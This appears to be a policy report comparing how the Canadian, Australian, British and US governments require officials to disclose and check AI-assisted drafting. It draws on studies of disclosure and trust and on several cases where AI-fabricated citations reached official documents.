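Canada has asked for more disclosure than the other governments covered here. In the first version of its guide, available as *Guide on the use of generative AI* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat told staff to indicate clearly that they had used generative AI to develop content, to notify recipients, and to inform people when AI had generated a message addressed to them. One of the main principles in the second version, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*,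 is to identify content "produced using generative AI", a phrase that could cover anything from a full draft to a paragraph that the tool only shortened.

In its September 2024 staff summary, the Government of Canada tells employees to indicate on the final product that they used generative AI, and not to pass off AI-generated content as their own work. The same page carries the notice "Generative AI (Copilot) was used in the editing of this document."

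The short notice names the tool and describes the task, so clear labelling need not take much effort. It leaves out which passages the tool changed and who checked them, but that hardly matters on a page of dos and don'ts. On the rent-subsidy note, the same sentence would leave out whether anyone has opened the three studies, which is what the minister most needs to know.

The Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister, provides a fuller example in its July 2025 report on the public service. According to The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation*, the office explained in a disclaimer about the section on AI that it had used an approved generative AI tool to help with plain language and brainstorming.

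Canada's summary also says staff cannot use AI for "legal and policy advice". This may only mean that they should not ask a chatbot what the policy ought to be. If it also forbids using AI to draft advice to a minister, an official who honestly labeled the rent-subsidy note would be admitting to breaking the rules.

The wording may since have become more precise. By October 2026, the Government of Canada's index page, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (2026), listed disclosing AI use as a subject under generative AI guidance.

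### What the rules mean for the rent-subsidy note

Suppose that the assistant wrote the first draft, the official rewrote parts of it and a manager approved the result.

| Rule | What it means for the note |
|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 interim guidance (Digital Transformation Agency) | Marking the note was optional, and the guidance covered only public tools |
| Australia, Department of Finance, 2026 | Disclose, on the stricter reading, because the note is policy advice |
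| Australia, National AI Centre | Label it and, because advice to a minister has a high impact, describe AI's role and the review |
| Canada, staff summary (Government of Canada) | Tell the manager and mark the final note |
| UK, Playbook (UK Government) | Signpost AI use if AI "created" the content; a recommendation only |
| UK, draft Knowledge Hub page (Government Digital Service) | Tell people, even if AI only edited the text |
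| UK, Government Communications | Does not cover the note, but would cover a press release about the minister's decision |
| UK, ATRS | Nothing for the drafter to do; the department may have to publish an entry on the assistant |
| US Department of the Interior | Acknowledge AI help; a "should", not a "must" |

### Should disclosure grow with AI's role?

Most of these rules treat disclosure as a yes-or-no question. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) argue for a sliding scale in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*. Their principles, written for policymakers, are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

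Fourie and colleagues base the duty to disclose AI use on legitimacy, arguing that people are more likely to accept a policy as legitimate if they can understand how officials drafted it. An official who doesn't disclose AI use is not a plagiarist, because plagiarism means taking another person's work and there is no person behind a model's output. If the purpose of disclosure is legitimacy, officials should explain more as the model's role moves from the language of a text to its substance. For the rent-subsidy note, a few words would do if the assistant had only tidied the sentences. If it had found and summarised the three studies, the official should explain that.

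The sliding scale also makes labels more informative. In a public service like Singapore's, where most officers regularly use AI tools, a label for any use would appear on so many documents that ministers would soon stop noticing it. They would have more reason to read a notice that appeared only when AI had shaped the evidence or the options.

The main difficulty is separating language from substance in policy writing. An assistant asked to shorten the note could drop the caveat that one of the studies covered a single city, and the official might count that as an edit. The scale also relies on officials to judge their own dependence on AI. Those who relied on it most would have the longest account to write and the strongest reason to understate their reliance.

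Fourie and colleagues think disclosure supports legitimacy only if officials have already applied the other four principles, so it does not make up for poor checking. Their own document ends with a disclosure of about a hundred words, in which they state that they used a model to help collect and synthesise sources, criticise parts of the text, draft the summary table and edit the final version. They also state that they verified the facts and sources and take responsibility for the content. A similar disclosure would fit in a five-page briefing note.

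The National AI Centre labels content by how much AI contributed, with separate grades for content that AI assisted, modified or generated, and more detail for content with a higher impact. Its sample disclosure for high-impact guidance states that AI helped to edit the text and that the team kept full editorial control. The centre is inconsistent in naming the middle grade, calling it "AI-modified" in one place and "AI-enhanced" in another.

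### Does disclosure reduce trust?

If AI labels make readers distrust good work, officials have a reason to leave them off. None of the experiments described here tested a label on a government document, so the evidence is indirect.

The closest evidence on how readers react to such disclosures comes from an experiment on news. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) compared articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. The 40 participants saw political and lifestyle news, with either low or high AI involvement. Prajod measured their trust with a questionnaire and recorded whether they checked sources and chose to subscribe. Trust and subscriptions fell only when the disclosure was detailed. Source-checking rose with both kinds of disclosure, and more with the detailed one.

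This is awkward for the CRAFT approach, which recommends the kind of fuller account that lowered trust when AI use is substantial. But lower trust is sometimes the right response. If an AI assistant chose the three studies and nobody has read them, the minister's office should trust the note less and look the studies up. The increase in source-checking is therefore the more useful result for a briefing note. The experiment had only 40 participants, though, so it could easily have missed a small loss of trust from one-line labels.

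Research on government use of AI concerns AI in general, and its results depend on how the AI is described. In the survey experiments in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), some participants read about AI that brought tangible benefits in routine tasks, while others read about purely human management. Trust in government averaged 3.71 in the AI group and 3.21 in the human group. But in another comparison, all three AI conditions reduced institutional trust relative to the human one. A notice that only mentions AI leaves readers to guess what the tool did, which could push trust either way.

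General assurances about ethical AI seem to do little to increase public trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an online experiment that Kleizen and colleagues ran in Belgium in 2023. Giving people general information about ethical AI in government projects had little effect on their trust or on their support for the policy. Existing attitudes, such as trust in government and concern about privacy, were better predictors. The review also describes a 2024 Portuguese survey, which found that transparency and strong regulation mattered most for building trust. People may value transparency as a principle without trusting a particular project more when it is transparent.

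### Do vague rules encourage concealment?

The best evidence on this comes from freelance work. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients. They then showed the clients' AI policies to another 100 freelancers and asked what the policies allowed.

In a study of freelancers and their clients, 16 of the 41 people interviewed disclosed AI use only when a client asked, five volunteered it and three would not disclose it at all. The others decided case by case or mentioned AI while stressing that they had stayed in control. In the surveys, 26% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 9% of freelancers said they would.

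Most of the freelancers thought AI was so common that mentioning it would be unnecessary or awkward, and fear was not their main reason for keeping quiet. Nearly two-thirds also believed that clients could usually spot AI use, but clients rated their own ability only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale. The same misunderstanding could easily arise in a ministry, where a drafter may assume that the manager can tell AI was used, while the manager assumes that the drafter would have mentioned it.

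Vague policies mostly led to honest mistakes. Freelancers had the most trouble judging whether a particular use was allowed under policies that permitted AI for "minor" or "major" tasks, because they and their clients classified tasks differently. For example, freelancers considered drafting emails minor, but clients considered it major when the email was going to a customer. Freelancers' planned AI use did not differ significantly from what they thought the policies allowed, which suggests they intended to comply.

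Freelancers were more likely to hide their use of AI under policies that banned it than under policies that encouraged it. Clients expected them to admit any breach of a ban, but the freelancers often reasoned that this would only confirm their misconduct. Canada's line about policy advice is therefore a bigger risk to honesty than the loose wording in Finance's test. Officials are likely to misjudge what "routine" and "significantly" mean, but an official who believes the rules forbid AI in ministerial advice has a reason to hide using it.

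Civil servants may be more or less open than freelancers about using AI. They have a duty of honesty, their managers can ask them directly, and one awkward admission is unlikely to cost them their job. But a reputation for relying on AI could follow them for years. Freelancers who had already worked under explicit AI policies were better at interpreting new ones, so clear rules and practice in applying them may also help in government.

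Hwang and colleagues recommend a "disclosure ladder". Minor uses might need no disclosure, supporting uses a brief note, and substantive contributions a summary of the process. Fully automated work might need advance approval or an audit. They also want policies to include examples and sample wording, such as an instruction to state which sections had AI assistance and describe the human review. For the rent-subsidy note, the disclosure would be a few lines naming the assistant, the sections it drafted and the person who checked the three studies against the originals.

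## What checking do the rules require, and does checking work?

A manager who knows that AI helped write a note still does not know whether the note is accurate. Someone has to check it against the evidence, and governments mostly give that job to the official who used the tool. They differ in how much guidance they give on how to do it.

### General duties and specific instructions

Many of the duties are general, such as staying accountable, using judgement and reviewing the output. The Australian Government's guidance on public tools consists largely of duties like these. It asks staff to check outputs for fairness, accuracy and bias, and makes them responsible for content they "create, share or use". That wording covers a manager who passes on a document as well as the person who drafted it. But it gives no method for checking, so an official who reread a draft and found it sensible could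 believe in good faith that they had checked it.

Individual Australian departments use slightly stronger words. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* (2025, updated August 2026) covers the preparation of briefings. Under the statement, a person "reviews and validates" AI-generated content, and staff treat it as a draft or a starting point for research, but the department does not define validation. The Attorney-General's Department requires staff to verify outputs independently, according to the copy of its statement on a website run by ANU Cybernetics at the Australian National University. "Independently" suggests looking outside the tool.

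The Attorney-General's Department deliberately avoided detailed rules. In iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM*, departmental official Spence argued that there is "absolutely no point giving people strict rules with AI", because the technology and its uses change too quickly. The department instead gives staff "guardrails", an idea it took from privacy law. Spence's argument works well against fixed lists of permitted tasks, but it is much weaker against strict rules for checking references, because opening a study and finding the quoted passage is the same job whichever model wrote the summary.

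The Government Digital Service's draft page for British officials is more concrete. Staff must check that the information is correct and that the text treats groups fairly, contains no stereotypes or discriminatory language, and meets accessibility rules. To check accuracy, the page suggests asking for sources and confirming figures. Anyone using an in-house tool must also report inaccurate, biased or harmful content to its developers, who may be able to prevent the same error in other people's drafts.

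Asking the AI assistant that wrote a draft for its sources is a weak check. It may give a correct link or a well-formed reference to a source that does not exist, and the official can tell which only by following the reference.

The same page also gives advice on saving energy, which attracted press coverage in September 2026, including *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots* (Haslam, 2026). Staff should use as few prompts as possible and pick the smallest model that will do the job, such as Gemini Flash instead of Gemini Pro. Smaller models generally make more factual mistakes, which leaves more for the reviewer to catch. The Canada School of Public Service, by contrast, recommends a stronger class of model for briefing notes than for emails and simple summaries.

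Canada gives the fullest instructions on checking. The Government of Canada's guide suggests comparing the text with information from trusted sources or having a colleague with expertise review it. The first version, by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, mentioned only trusted sources. Staff should not use content whose quality they cannot confirm, or treat a tool as a search engine unless it provides sources they can verify. They should also validate AI content they plan to use as evidence in developing policy, such as the three studies in the rent-subsidy note. The government's one-page summary for staff, *Generative AI in your daily work*, rules out using AI for fact-checking, so an official could not ask a second chatbot to confirm what the first one wrote.

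One line in the Canadian guide is hard to apply: "Don't use generative AI when factual accuracy or data integrity is needed." Read literally, it would forbid most of the drafting that the rest of the guide permits. Every briefing note needs factual accuracy, for example, yet the guide allows officials to draft briefing notes with AI if they make sure the content is accurate. Perhaps the line means that nobody should rely on unchecked output for facts.

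Australia's Department of Finance tells staff to review all AI outputs and to seek a second opinion or escalate "if something seems off". According to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*, the guidance covers Microsoft 365 Copilot as well as public chatbots, so it would apply to a note that an official drafted with an approved assistant. But when a model misreports a study, the result is usually plausible, so it doesn't seem off to the person reviewing it.

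The UK Government's Playbook covers checking across the whole AI system. Its fourth principle calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages", which includes having people validate high-risk decisions influenced by AI. Where nobody can review an answer before it goes out, as with a live chatbot, the department should keep control through testing, regular checks and a way for users to report problems. The Playbook's data protection chapter adds that the amount of human involvement should depend on the output's complexity, its potential effect and the specialist knowledge it requires.

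On that basis, a note about housing economics should go to someone who knows the subject. But the chapter mainly covers decisions that affect individuals, and the fourth principle applies to decisions, not footnotes. A minister who weighs the options and chooses one has arguably validated the decision, even if they never learn that one of the studies does not exist.

### Who answers for the note?

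None of these rules changes who signs the note. The senior official who sends it to the minister is still responsible for it, and the drafter answers to that official. In Canada, the drafter is explicitly responsible for the accuracy of an AI-assisted briefing note.

Layers of review can still undermine one another. The Government of Canada lists editing a draft that "will go through additional reviews and approvals" as an example of a low-risk use. If the drafter checks less carefully because others will review the draft, and the reviewers leave the references to the drafter as usual, nobody reads the cited studies.

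The drafter could prevent this by writing down what they checked, but the rules mostly don't require it. The UK Government asks for clearly documented review and escalation processes, which means describing how review works, not logging each review. The Australian Government advises agencies to build "human validation requirements" and documentation of AI use into their governance, but leaves the details to them. Canada expects staff to document activities and decisions of business value, but considers drafting with AI more likely to produce only short-lived information.

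None of these instructions sets a minimum time for a review. Canada comes closest to setting a standard for how to review, although it offers its two methods only as examples. Canada also tells staff not to generate material they lack the expertise to verify, while the Department of Finance requires staff to complete a course on AI fundamentals first. A course on AI does not teach housing economics, so only the Canadian rule addresses whether the reviewer can judge the studies, and it relies on officials to assess their own expertise.

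### Checking the three studies

Suppose the rent-subsidy note has three citations, each with a different fault. One study does not exist. Another exists, but the note reports that landlords absorbed 13% of a subsidy through higher rents when the study found 31%. The third is real and quoted correctly, but it covered a single city and the note applies it to the whole country.

A search for the title would expose the invented study in about a minute. It would not catch the misquoted study, which would turn up with the right authors in the right journal, so someone has to open that study, find the passage and compare the figures. The single-city study takes still more work, because someone has to read how the researchers did it, or already know, and consider whether the result would hold elsewhere.

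| Rules | What the official has to do about the citations | Would this catch the misquoted study? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Playbook (UK Government) | Nothing specific; people validate high-risk decisions | Not unless the department's own review process adds a check |
| UK, draft Knowledge Hub page (Government Digital Service) | Ask for sources and confirm figures | Yes, if the official looks up the 13% in the study itself |
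| Australia, guidance on public tools (Australian Government) | Check for accuracy, fairness and bias | Only if the official takes this to mean opening the study; the guidance does not cover approved tools |
| Australia, Department of Finance | Verify outputs; seek a second opinion if something seems off | Only if the official opens the study or someone finds 13% suspicious |
| Australia, Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Review and validate the content | Depends on what the reviewer thinks validation involves |
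| Australia, Attorney-General's Department | Verify outputs independently | Yes, if the official goes to the study to do so |
| Canada, guide (Government of Canada) | Check against trusted sources or ask an expert colleague; validate evidence | Yes, if the trusted source is the study; an expert might miss it |

Canada's rules are the most likely to catch the misquotation. The British instruction to confirm figures would work here because the error is a wrong number, but it could miss a note that reversed a study's conclusion without giving a figure.

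An expert colleague is less reliable here than the Canadian guide implies. A housing economist would notice a result far out of line with other research, but 13% and 31% could both look reasonable. The expert is much more useful for the single-city study, where the quotation is accurate but the note misuses it. The two Canadian methods therefore catch different errors, and a note that a minister may act on needs both, although the guide joins them with "or".

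The rules could easily require a page number beside each reference. The drafter would have to find the passage to supply the number. An AI assistant can invent page numbers, but the manager would quickly expose that with a spot check, which would take a couple of minutes per reference.

The fairness checks also apply to the note. A careful reader would notice the stereotype in a draft that described tenants who receive subsidies as unwilling to work, but could more easily miss that the draft never mentioned disabled tenants. In its staff summary, the Government of Canada asks officials to check that the output is representative as well as free of harmful stereotypes, which at least prompts them to look for what is missing.

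### Do people notice the errors?

All these rules rely on a human reviewer to find the mistakes in a draft. The Government of Canada is not confident that reviewers will find them. It warns staff about automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's results even when other information contradicts them. It also advises staff to form their own views before asking a tool for ideas.

That advice has some experimental support. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's first version cited a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before accepting a suggestion, can reduce over-reliance on AI. Their paper concerned decisions made with AI advice, not the review of a five-page draft. For the rent-subsidy note, the nearest equivalent would be for the official to list the options and main evidence before opening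 the assistant.

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by Britain's Department for Business and Trade, provides evidence from real office work. The department issued 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot from October to December 2024, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff. It asked licence holders to keep a diary of each use for a week in November. It analysed 300 diaries, a 32% response rate, and volunteers wrote 82% of them. The diaries described 1,424 uses, including 114 in which staff drafted a report or briefing.

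One question was whether people had encountered "false or misleading information presented as fact" while using Copilot. Of the respondents, 22% said yes, 43% said no, 11% did not know, 22% left the question blank and 3% had not used the tool.

These answers do not show how good people were at catching errors. The 22% of respondents who reported false information from Copilot may be the only ones who received any. The others may also have received some but missed it, been unsure or not reported it. The department could not tell whether the people who left the question blank had failed to spot errors, could not remember whether they had seen any, or did not want to answer. Interviewees who used Copilot only for limited tasks, such as improving the tone of an email they had written, tended to see few mistakes, probably because they had supplied the facts themselves.

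In the diaries, staff also reported spending less time on checking than they would have without Copilot in 51% of cases where they used it to write an email, and in 48% of cases where they used it to summarise a meeting. Checking took longer in 30% of cases involving slides. Staff may have spent less time because the drafts were cleaner or because they checked less carefully. The department grouped people who had not checked at all with those who found the comparison impossible, so the results don't show how often staff skipped checking.

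Interviewees generally reported checking outputs before using them. Some admitted that they might review an output less thoroughly if they did not plan to share it. This is reasonable for private notes, but they get reused. An official might ask for a summary of the three studies for their own use, skim it, and paste a paragraph into the briefing a week later.

The department also watched 11 people work, six with Copilot and five without. Some analysed a fictional dataset in Excel and presented the results on a slide. Others summarised the similarities and differences between two reports, then wrote a short email about them to senior colleagues. An analyst marked their work on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

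| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4 | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |
| Data analysis in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |
| PowerPoint slides | 1.5 | 5 | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |

Of these tasks, the summary is the closest to the paragraph on the three studies, and the result is encouraging because people with Copilot were more accurate and finished 29 minutes sooner. The Excel and PowerPoint results are a reason to be careful with numbers. Participants could correct their work before handing it in, so whatever checking the Copilot users did was not enough. But each group had only two or three people per task, so one weak participant could have produced any of these gaps. The department advises caution with the figures.

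The results are also two years old, and the models behind office assistants have improved a great deal since. There are probably fewer errors to catch now, but reviewers may not catch the ones that remain, since someone who has found nothing wrong in the last twenty drafts has less reason to look hard at the next. Evaluations of this kind also tend to arrive late. The Department for Business and Trade tested a second assistant, Redbox, from December 2024 to March 2025, and the evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out 18 months after the trial ended. By then the department had renamed the tool and a new ministry had taken over its work.

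A department can also check AI text by sampling it. The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a blog post critical of the system, reports that the ministry checked 203 of these summaries and 45 failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so a failure could be anything from a wrong date to the omission of a threat to someone's life.

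Even so, counting the faulty outputs in a known total is more useful than asking users whether they remember seeing mistakes. A housing department could do this for references by sampling its AI-assisted notes every few months, opening every study they cite and counting the errors. That would measure the accuracy of finished notes after the required checks.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

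The Department for Business and Trade's figures allow a rough test of the objection that an official who has to open every source might as well write the note unaided. Respondents estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 1.5 hours on each document they drafted. When the department counted the time as lost if people did not use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the average fell to 1.3 hours. For summarising research, the average fell from 1.6 hours to 0.8.

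A saving of 1.3 hours is 78 minutes, so the official could spend up to 26 minutes checking each of the three studies before losing the saving. Finding a study and comparing one passage should usually take less than that, but reading the whole study would often take more. If the official had used Copilot only to summarise the research, the saving would be 48 minutes, or 16 minutes per study. Checking the quotations therefore probably preserves some of the saving, while reading all three studies in full probably does not.

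However, a typical use of the tool may have saved little time. Before the adjustments, the department's plots of time saved centred on roughly zero for every type of task, and most of the outliers were positive, which suggests that a few large savings raised the average. If so, an official writing a typical note would have almost no saved time left for checking. Some respondents probably included their checking when they recorded how long a task took, though, and for them only additional checking would reduce the saving.

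The objection also gets the comparison slightly wrong, because anyone who cites studies in a note to a minister has to read at least the relevant parts, with or without AI. If the diarists counted that reading in their estimates of how long a task would have taken without Copilot, some of the time they reported saving was reading that nobody did. The assistant's real saving is in the writing, and it may be modest for a five-page note.

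This fits what staff told the department. Interviewees in legal and policy roles, where exact wording and context matter, found Copilot less suitable than those in human resources or communications did. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had improved productivity, but it collected only limited data on this.

Software could make checking faster. According to *From Redbox to Assist* (2026), the Department for Business and Trade's renamed assistant, DBT Assist, now helps to quality-check submissions to ministers. A tool like this could do more for the rent-subsidy note if it had access to the three studies. It could then show each cited passage next to the sentence that relies on it, and the official could compare the two in seconds. With only the note, it could comment on structure and style but could not detect that 13% should be 31%. Canada's rule against fact-checking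 with AI would stop officials there from relying on the tool to decide whether a figure is correct, but probably not from using it to find the relevant page.

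## What happened when AI errors reached official documents?

Between May 2025 and July 2026, outsiders found references to nonexistent studies in at least five official documents, two of them written by consultants. Searching for the titles online would have exposed most of these errors before publication.

### The US notices on teen pregnancy

On 23 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued two notices inviting applications for grants from the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, for which Congress had set aside $101 million. Under new conditions, every grantee had to promote abstinence and teach "body literacy", which HHS described as understanding how the body works when it is healthy. HHS cited seven articles in support of body literacy.

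Kate Talmor, a lawyer for grant recipients who sued over the new conditions, looked up all seven citations and could not find five of them as cited. Two seemed to be invented. The other three resembled real articles in different journals, but those articles did not support HHS's claims, according to *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an analysis by the accountability journalism site Crosscheck. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex.

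In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), dated 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" HHS cited them for. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI. He wrote "appear" because the case was at an early stage and he was relying on Talmor's sworn statement. Press accounts were firmer. The headline of HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) stated that the judge found HHS used fake sources.

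HHS has not settled the question. Government lawyers defended the policy on its merits in HHS's *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) without mentioning the citations. The plaintiffs wrote in Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that HHS had offered "no defense" of them. The government's lawyers had nine days to answer and said they could not fully discuss the merits in that time, so their silence is not an admission. HHS did not immediately respond when Education Week (2026) asked about the ruling.

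Judge Cooper decided the case under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court block a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored the evidence or did not explain its reasons. The deadline for agencies to develop staff policies on generative AI had passed six months before the notices came out. The Act requires sound reasons whether a person or a model wrote them, so Cooper did not need such a policy to rule against HHS.

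The false references were a small part of the judge's reasoning. He also objected to vague terms, to a general abstinence requirement that HHS had not justified, and to a change in policy that it had barely acknowledged. HHS itself had conceded a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. The policy would very probably have failed in court even if all seven footnotes had been accurate.

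Crosscheck gives the footnotes more weight, arguing that the false ones appeared exactly where the law required evidence. Congress reserves three-quarters of the grant money for copying programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and no such programme centred on body literacy. Invented references could plausibly arise this way, because a model asked to support a claim that researchers have hardly studied has little real work to cite and may produce a reference anyway. Nobody has shown that this happened at HHS.

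Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from applying the new policy until a final ruling. He did not restore funding to the roughly 50 organisations whose grants HHS had already cancelled, because it was unclear whether his court had the power to do so. In late September, with less than a week left in the financial year, HHS had spent about $500,000 of the $101 million, according to a letter from members of Congress that NPR reported in *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026). Hennepin County, one of the plaintiffs, later alleged that the government had illegally awarded programme money to a contractor with links to Trump, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*. The funding dispute comes from the policy and would exist without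 the footnotes.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national policy on AI on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. Two weeks later the news site News24 reported that the draft cited academic work that did not exist. ITWeb credits News24 with the discovery. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), at least 10% of the draft's academic references were invented.

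The department at first acknowledged discrepancies but said they did not affect the substance of the policy, according to African Insider. On 26 April, after internal inquiries had confirmed the problem, the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft in a statement on X, which the law firm Fasken (2026) reproduces. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue".

Malatsi called AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation", according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). His inference is stronger evidence than a newspaper's guess because he had the results of the department's own inquiries, but it is weaker than an official admitting to having used a tool.

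The country had no national AI policy in place while the drafters were writing this one. Nozulela (2026) reported that Malatsi called the incident a serious failure of quality control and promised to hold those responsible to account. *Malatsi withdraws AI policy after fictitious sources scandal* (McLeod, 2026) quotes him calling this "consequence management". A notice in the government gazette later formalised the withdrawal, which ended the consultation when it was barely a quarter complete. The department still aimed to finish the policy in the 2026/27 financial year.

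### A health workforce plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

In May 2025 the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, published a 526-page plan for dealing with its shortage of nurses and doctors. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it for just under C$1.6 million. Six months later the Independent, a news outlet in the province, reported that the plan cited several papers that did not exist.

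Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reports that Deloitte used invented papers in its cost-effectiveness analysis and credited real researchers with work they had not done. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor at Dalhousie University, found her name on a nonexistent paper with six co-authors, only three of whom she had ever worked with.

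Deloitte Canada said it had not used AI to write the report but had "selectively used" it "to support a small number of research citations". It promised to correct those citations and stood by the report's recommendations.

The Canadian guide described in earlier sections did not apply, because it covers federal institutions and this was a provincial contract with a private firm. When Paoli wrote in late November, the uncorrected report was still on the government's website, the province had not commented publicly, and nobody had announced a refund. By then, the ministers who would have had to explain the plan were no longer in office, because the government that commissioned it had lost power.

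### A welfare review in Australia

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page review by Deloitte's Australian firm of the system that checks whether people on welfare meet their obligations. The review cost about US$290,000. A researcher noticed that it cited papers that did not exist and included a fabricated quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

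A false quotation from a judge is arguably worse than a false study, since a department may rely on the judgment to decide what it can lawfully do to people. The quotation is also easier to disprove, because courts publish their judgments and anyone can search the text.

Deloitte disclosed its use of AI only in a revised version, which was on the department's website by early October. The firm said it had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models. It wrote that its corrections "in no way impact or affect the substantive content". Paoli reported that Deloitte had to repay part of its fee.

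Australia's interim guidance at the time covered agency staff and public AI tools. It did not apply to Deloitte's report, because the drafters were not agency staff and Azure OpenAI is a service for organisations, not a public tool.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

HHS had a similar episode a year before the teen pregnancy notices. In May 2025, a White House commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a broad assessment of children's health, often called the MAHA report. The Washington Post counted 522 footnotes in the first version. At least 21 contained dead links, and several of the cited studies did not exist, according to HealthDay.

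The dead links alone are weak evidence of AI use, because web pages move. The Post found stronger evidence in some of the web addresses, which contained a tag that ChatGPT attaches to its citations. Somebody must have copied those links from a ChatGPT answer, but the tag does not show who did it or whether ChatGPT wrote any of the text. The White House blamed the errors on formatting and issued a corrected version.

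When the MAHA report came out, the OMB deadline for staff policies was still seven months away. It had passed by the time HHS published the teen pregnancy notices. Different people may have written the report and the notices, but the embarrassment over the report evidently did not lead HHS to check the references in the notices before publishing them.

### Who found the errors

| Document | Who found the errors | Time after publication | Evidence that AI was the cause |
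|---|---|---|---|
| HHS notices | A lawyer suing the department | About three weeks | The judge's remark about a "hallmark"; no finding |
| South African draft policy | News24 | About two weeks | The minister's inference after internal inquiries |
| Newfoundland and Labrador plan | The Independent | Six months | Deloitte admitted using AI for some citations |
| Australian welfare review | A researcher | Under three months | Deloitte admitted using a model on the report |
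| MAHA report | Journalists | About a week | A ChatGPT tag in some links |

Everyone in the second column worked outside the government concerned. They had a motive to look and needed no special access, because the documents and catalogues of academic articles were public. An official could have done the same checks in an afternoon.

The two consultants' reports are the only cases in which anyone admitted using AI, and even there nobody has published an account of how each false reference got in. In all five cases, the link between the tool and the errors is still an inference, though not a large leap. People also invented and garbled references before language models existed. Three of the HHS citations, which had nearly correct titles but the wrong journals, could have come from careless notes.

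### How the false references got through

Deloitte Canada's statement suggests that somebody wrote the argument first and then used AI to find support for it. Malatsi's explanation fits the same sequence. Researchers normally read a study, learn something from it and then cite it, so a reference is evidence that somebody has opened the source. A reference that a tool supplies for an existing claim looks the same but is not evidence that anyone has read the study. The order cannot be confirmed in any of the five cases without the drafting history.

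Many of the rules in earlier sections cover drafting, but a person who writes every sentence and then asks an AI assistant for three supporting studies may not think of that as drafting with AI. Disclosure rules based on how much text a tool produced would also not cover it, since the reference list may be a tiny share of the words.

The approval process did not catch the errors either. Nozulela reported that South Africa's Cabinet approved the draft policy at two meetings, on 25 March and 1 April, before the department published it. Ministers, like the managers who clear a briefing note, tend to leave checking the references to the drafters. The two approvals therefore did not make the references more accurate, but they probably made everyone more confident in the document.

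Whether a spot check would have worked depends on the share of references that are false. In the HHS notices, only two of the seven articles went unchallenged, so anyone who looked up three would have hit at least one of the challenged ones. False references in South Africa's list were harder to catch this way. If one reference in ten is false, a manager who looks up five at random has about a 41% chance of finding a false one (1 − 0.9⁵), and would have to look up 22 to reach 90%. A quick sample works well for a short note, but it can easily miss a few invented entries in a long policy, where it makes more sense to check every reference.

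The South African department, Deloitte Canada and Deloitte Australia each maintained that the errors did not affect the substance. This can be true if an author misattributed a real study that supports the point. But if the study does not exist, either the finding relied on it and has lost its support, or the finding never needed the citation. Deloitte Canada's position is the hardest to accept, because the Independent found invented papers cited in support of the cost-effectiveness analysis. Malatsi dropped the South African department's defence within days.

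A US agency facing a lawsuit has less room than a consultant to correct a footnote and keep its conclusion. At the hearing, government lawyers offered a milder reading of the HHS conditions, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to consider it because a court may judge an agency only on the reasons it gave when it acted. Under the same principle, HHS could not defend the notices with better studies found afterwards, although it could issue new notices.

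### Rules for contractors and consultants

Codes of conduct and most staff policies on AI bind officials. The US Department of the Interior extends its policy to contractors and affiliates, so managers can enforce it against people who work alongside its staff. It is less clear what such a policy can do about a consultancy that writes a report on its own computers with its own tools. In that case, the department's main protection is its contract with the consultancy.

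Some governments had begun asking suppliers about AI before either Deloitte report came to light. In April 2025, on the day it issued its memorandum on staff policies, OMB sent agencies another on buying AI, which asked them to consider requiring vendors to disclose any AI they use in carrying out a contract. Since March 2024, Britain's Cabinet Office has offered departments questions about AI that they can choose to ask bidders.

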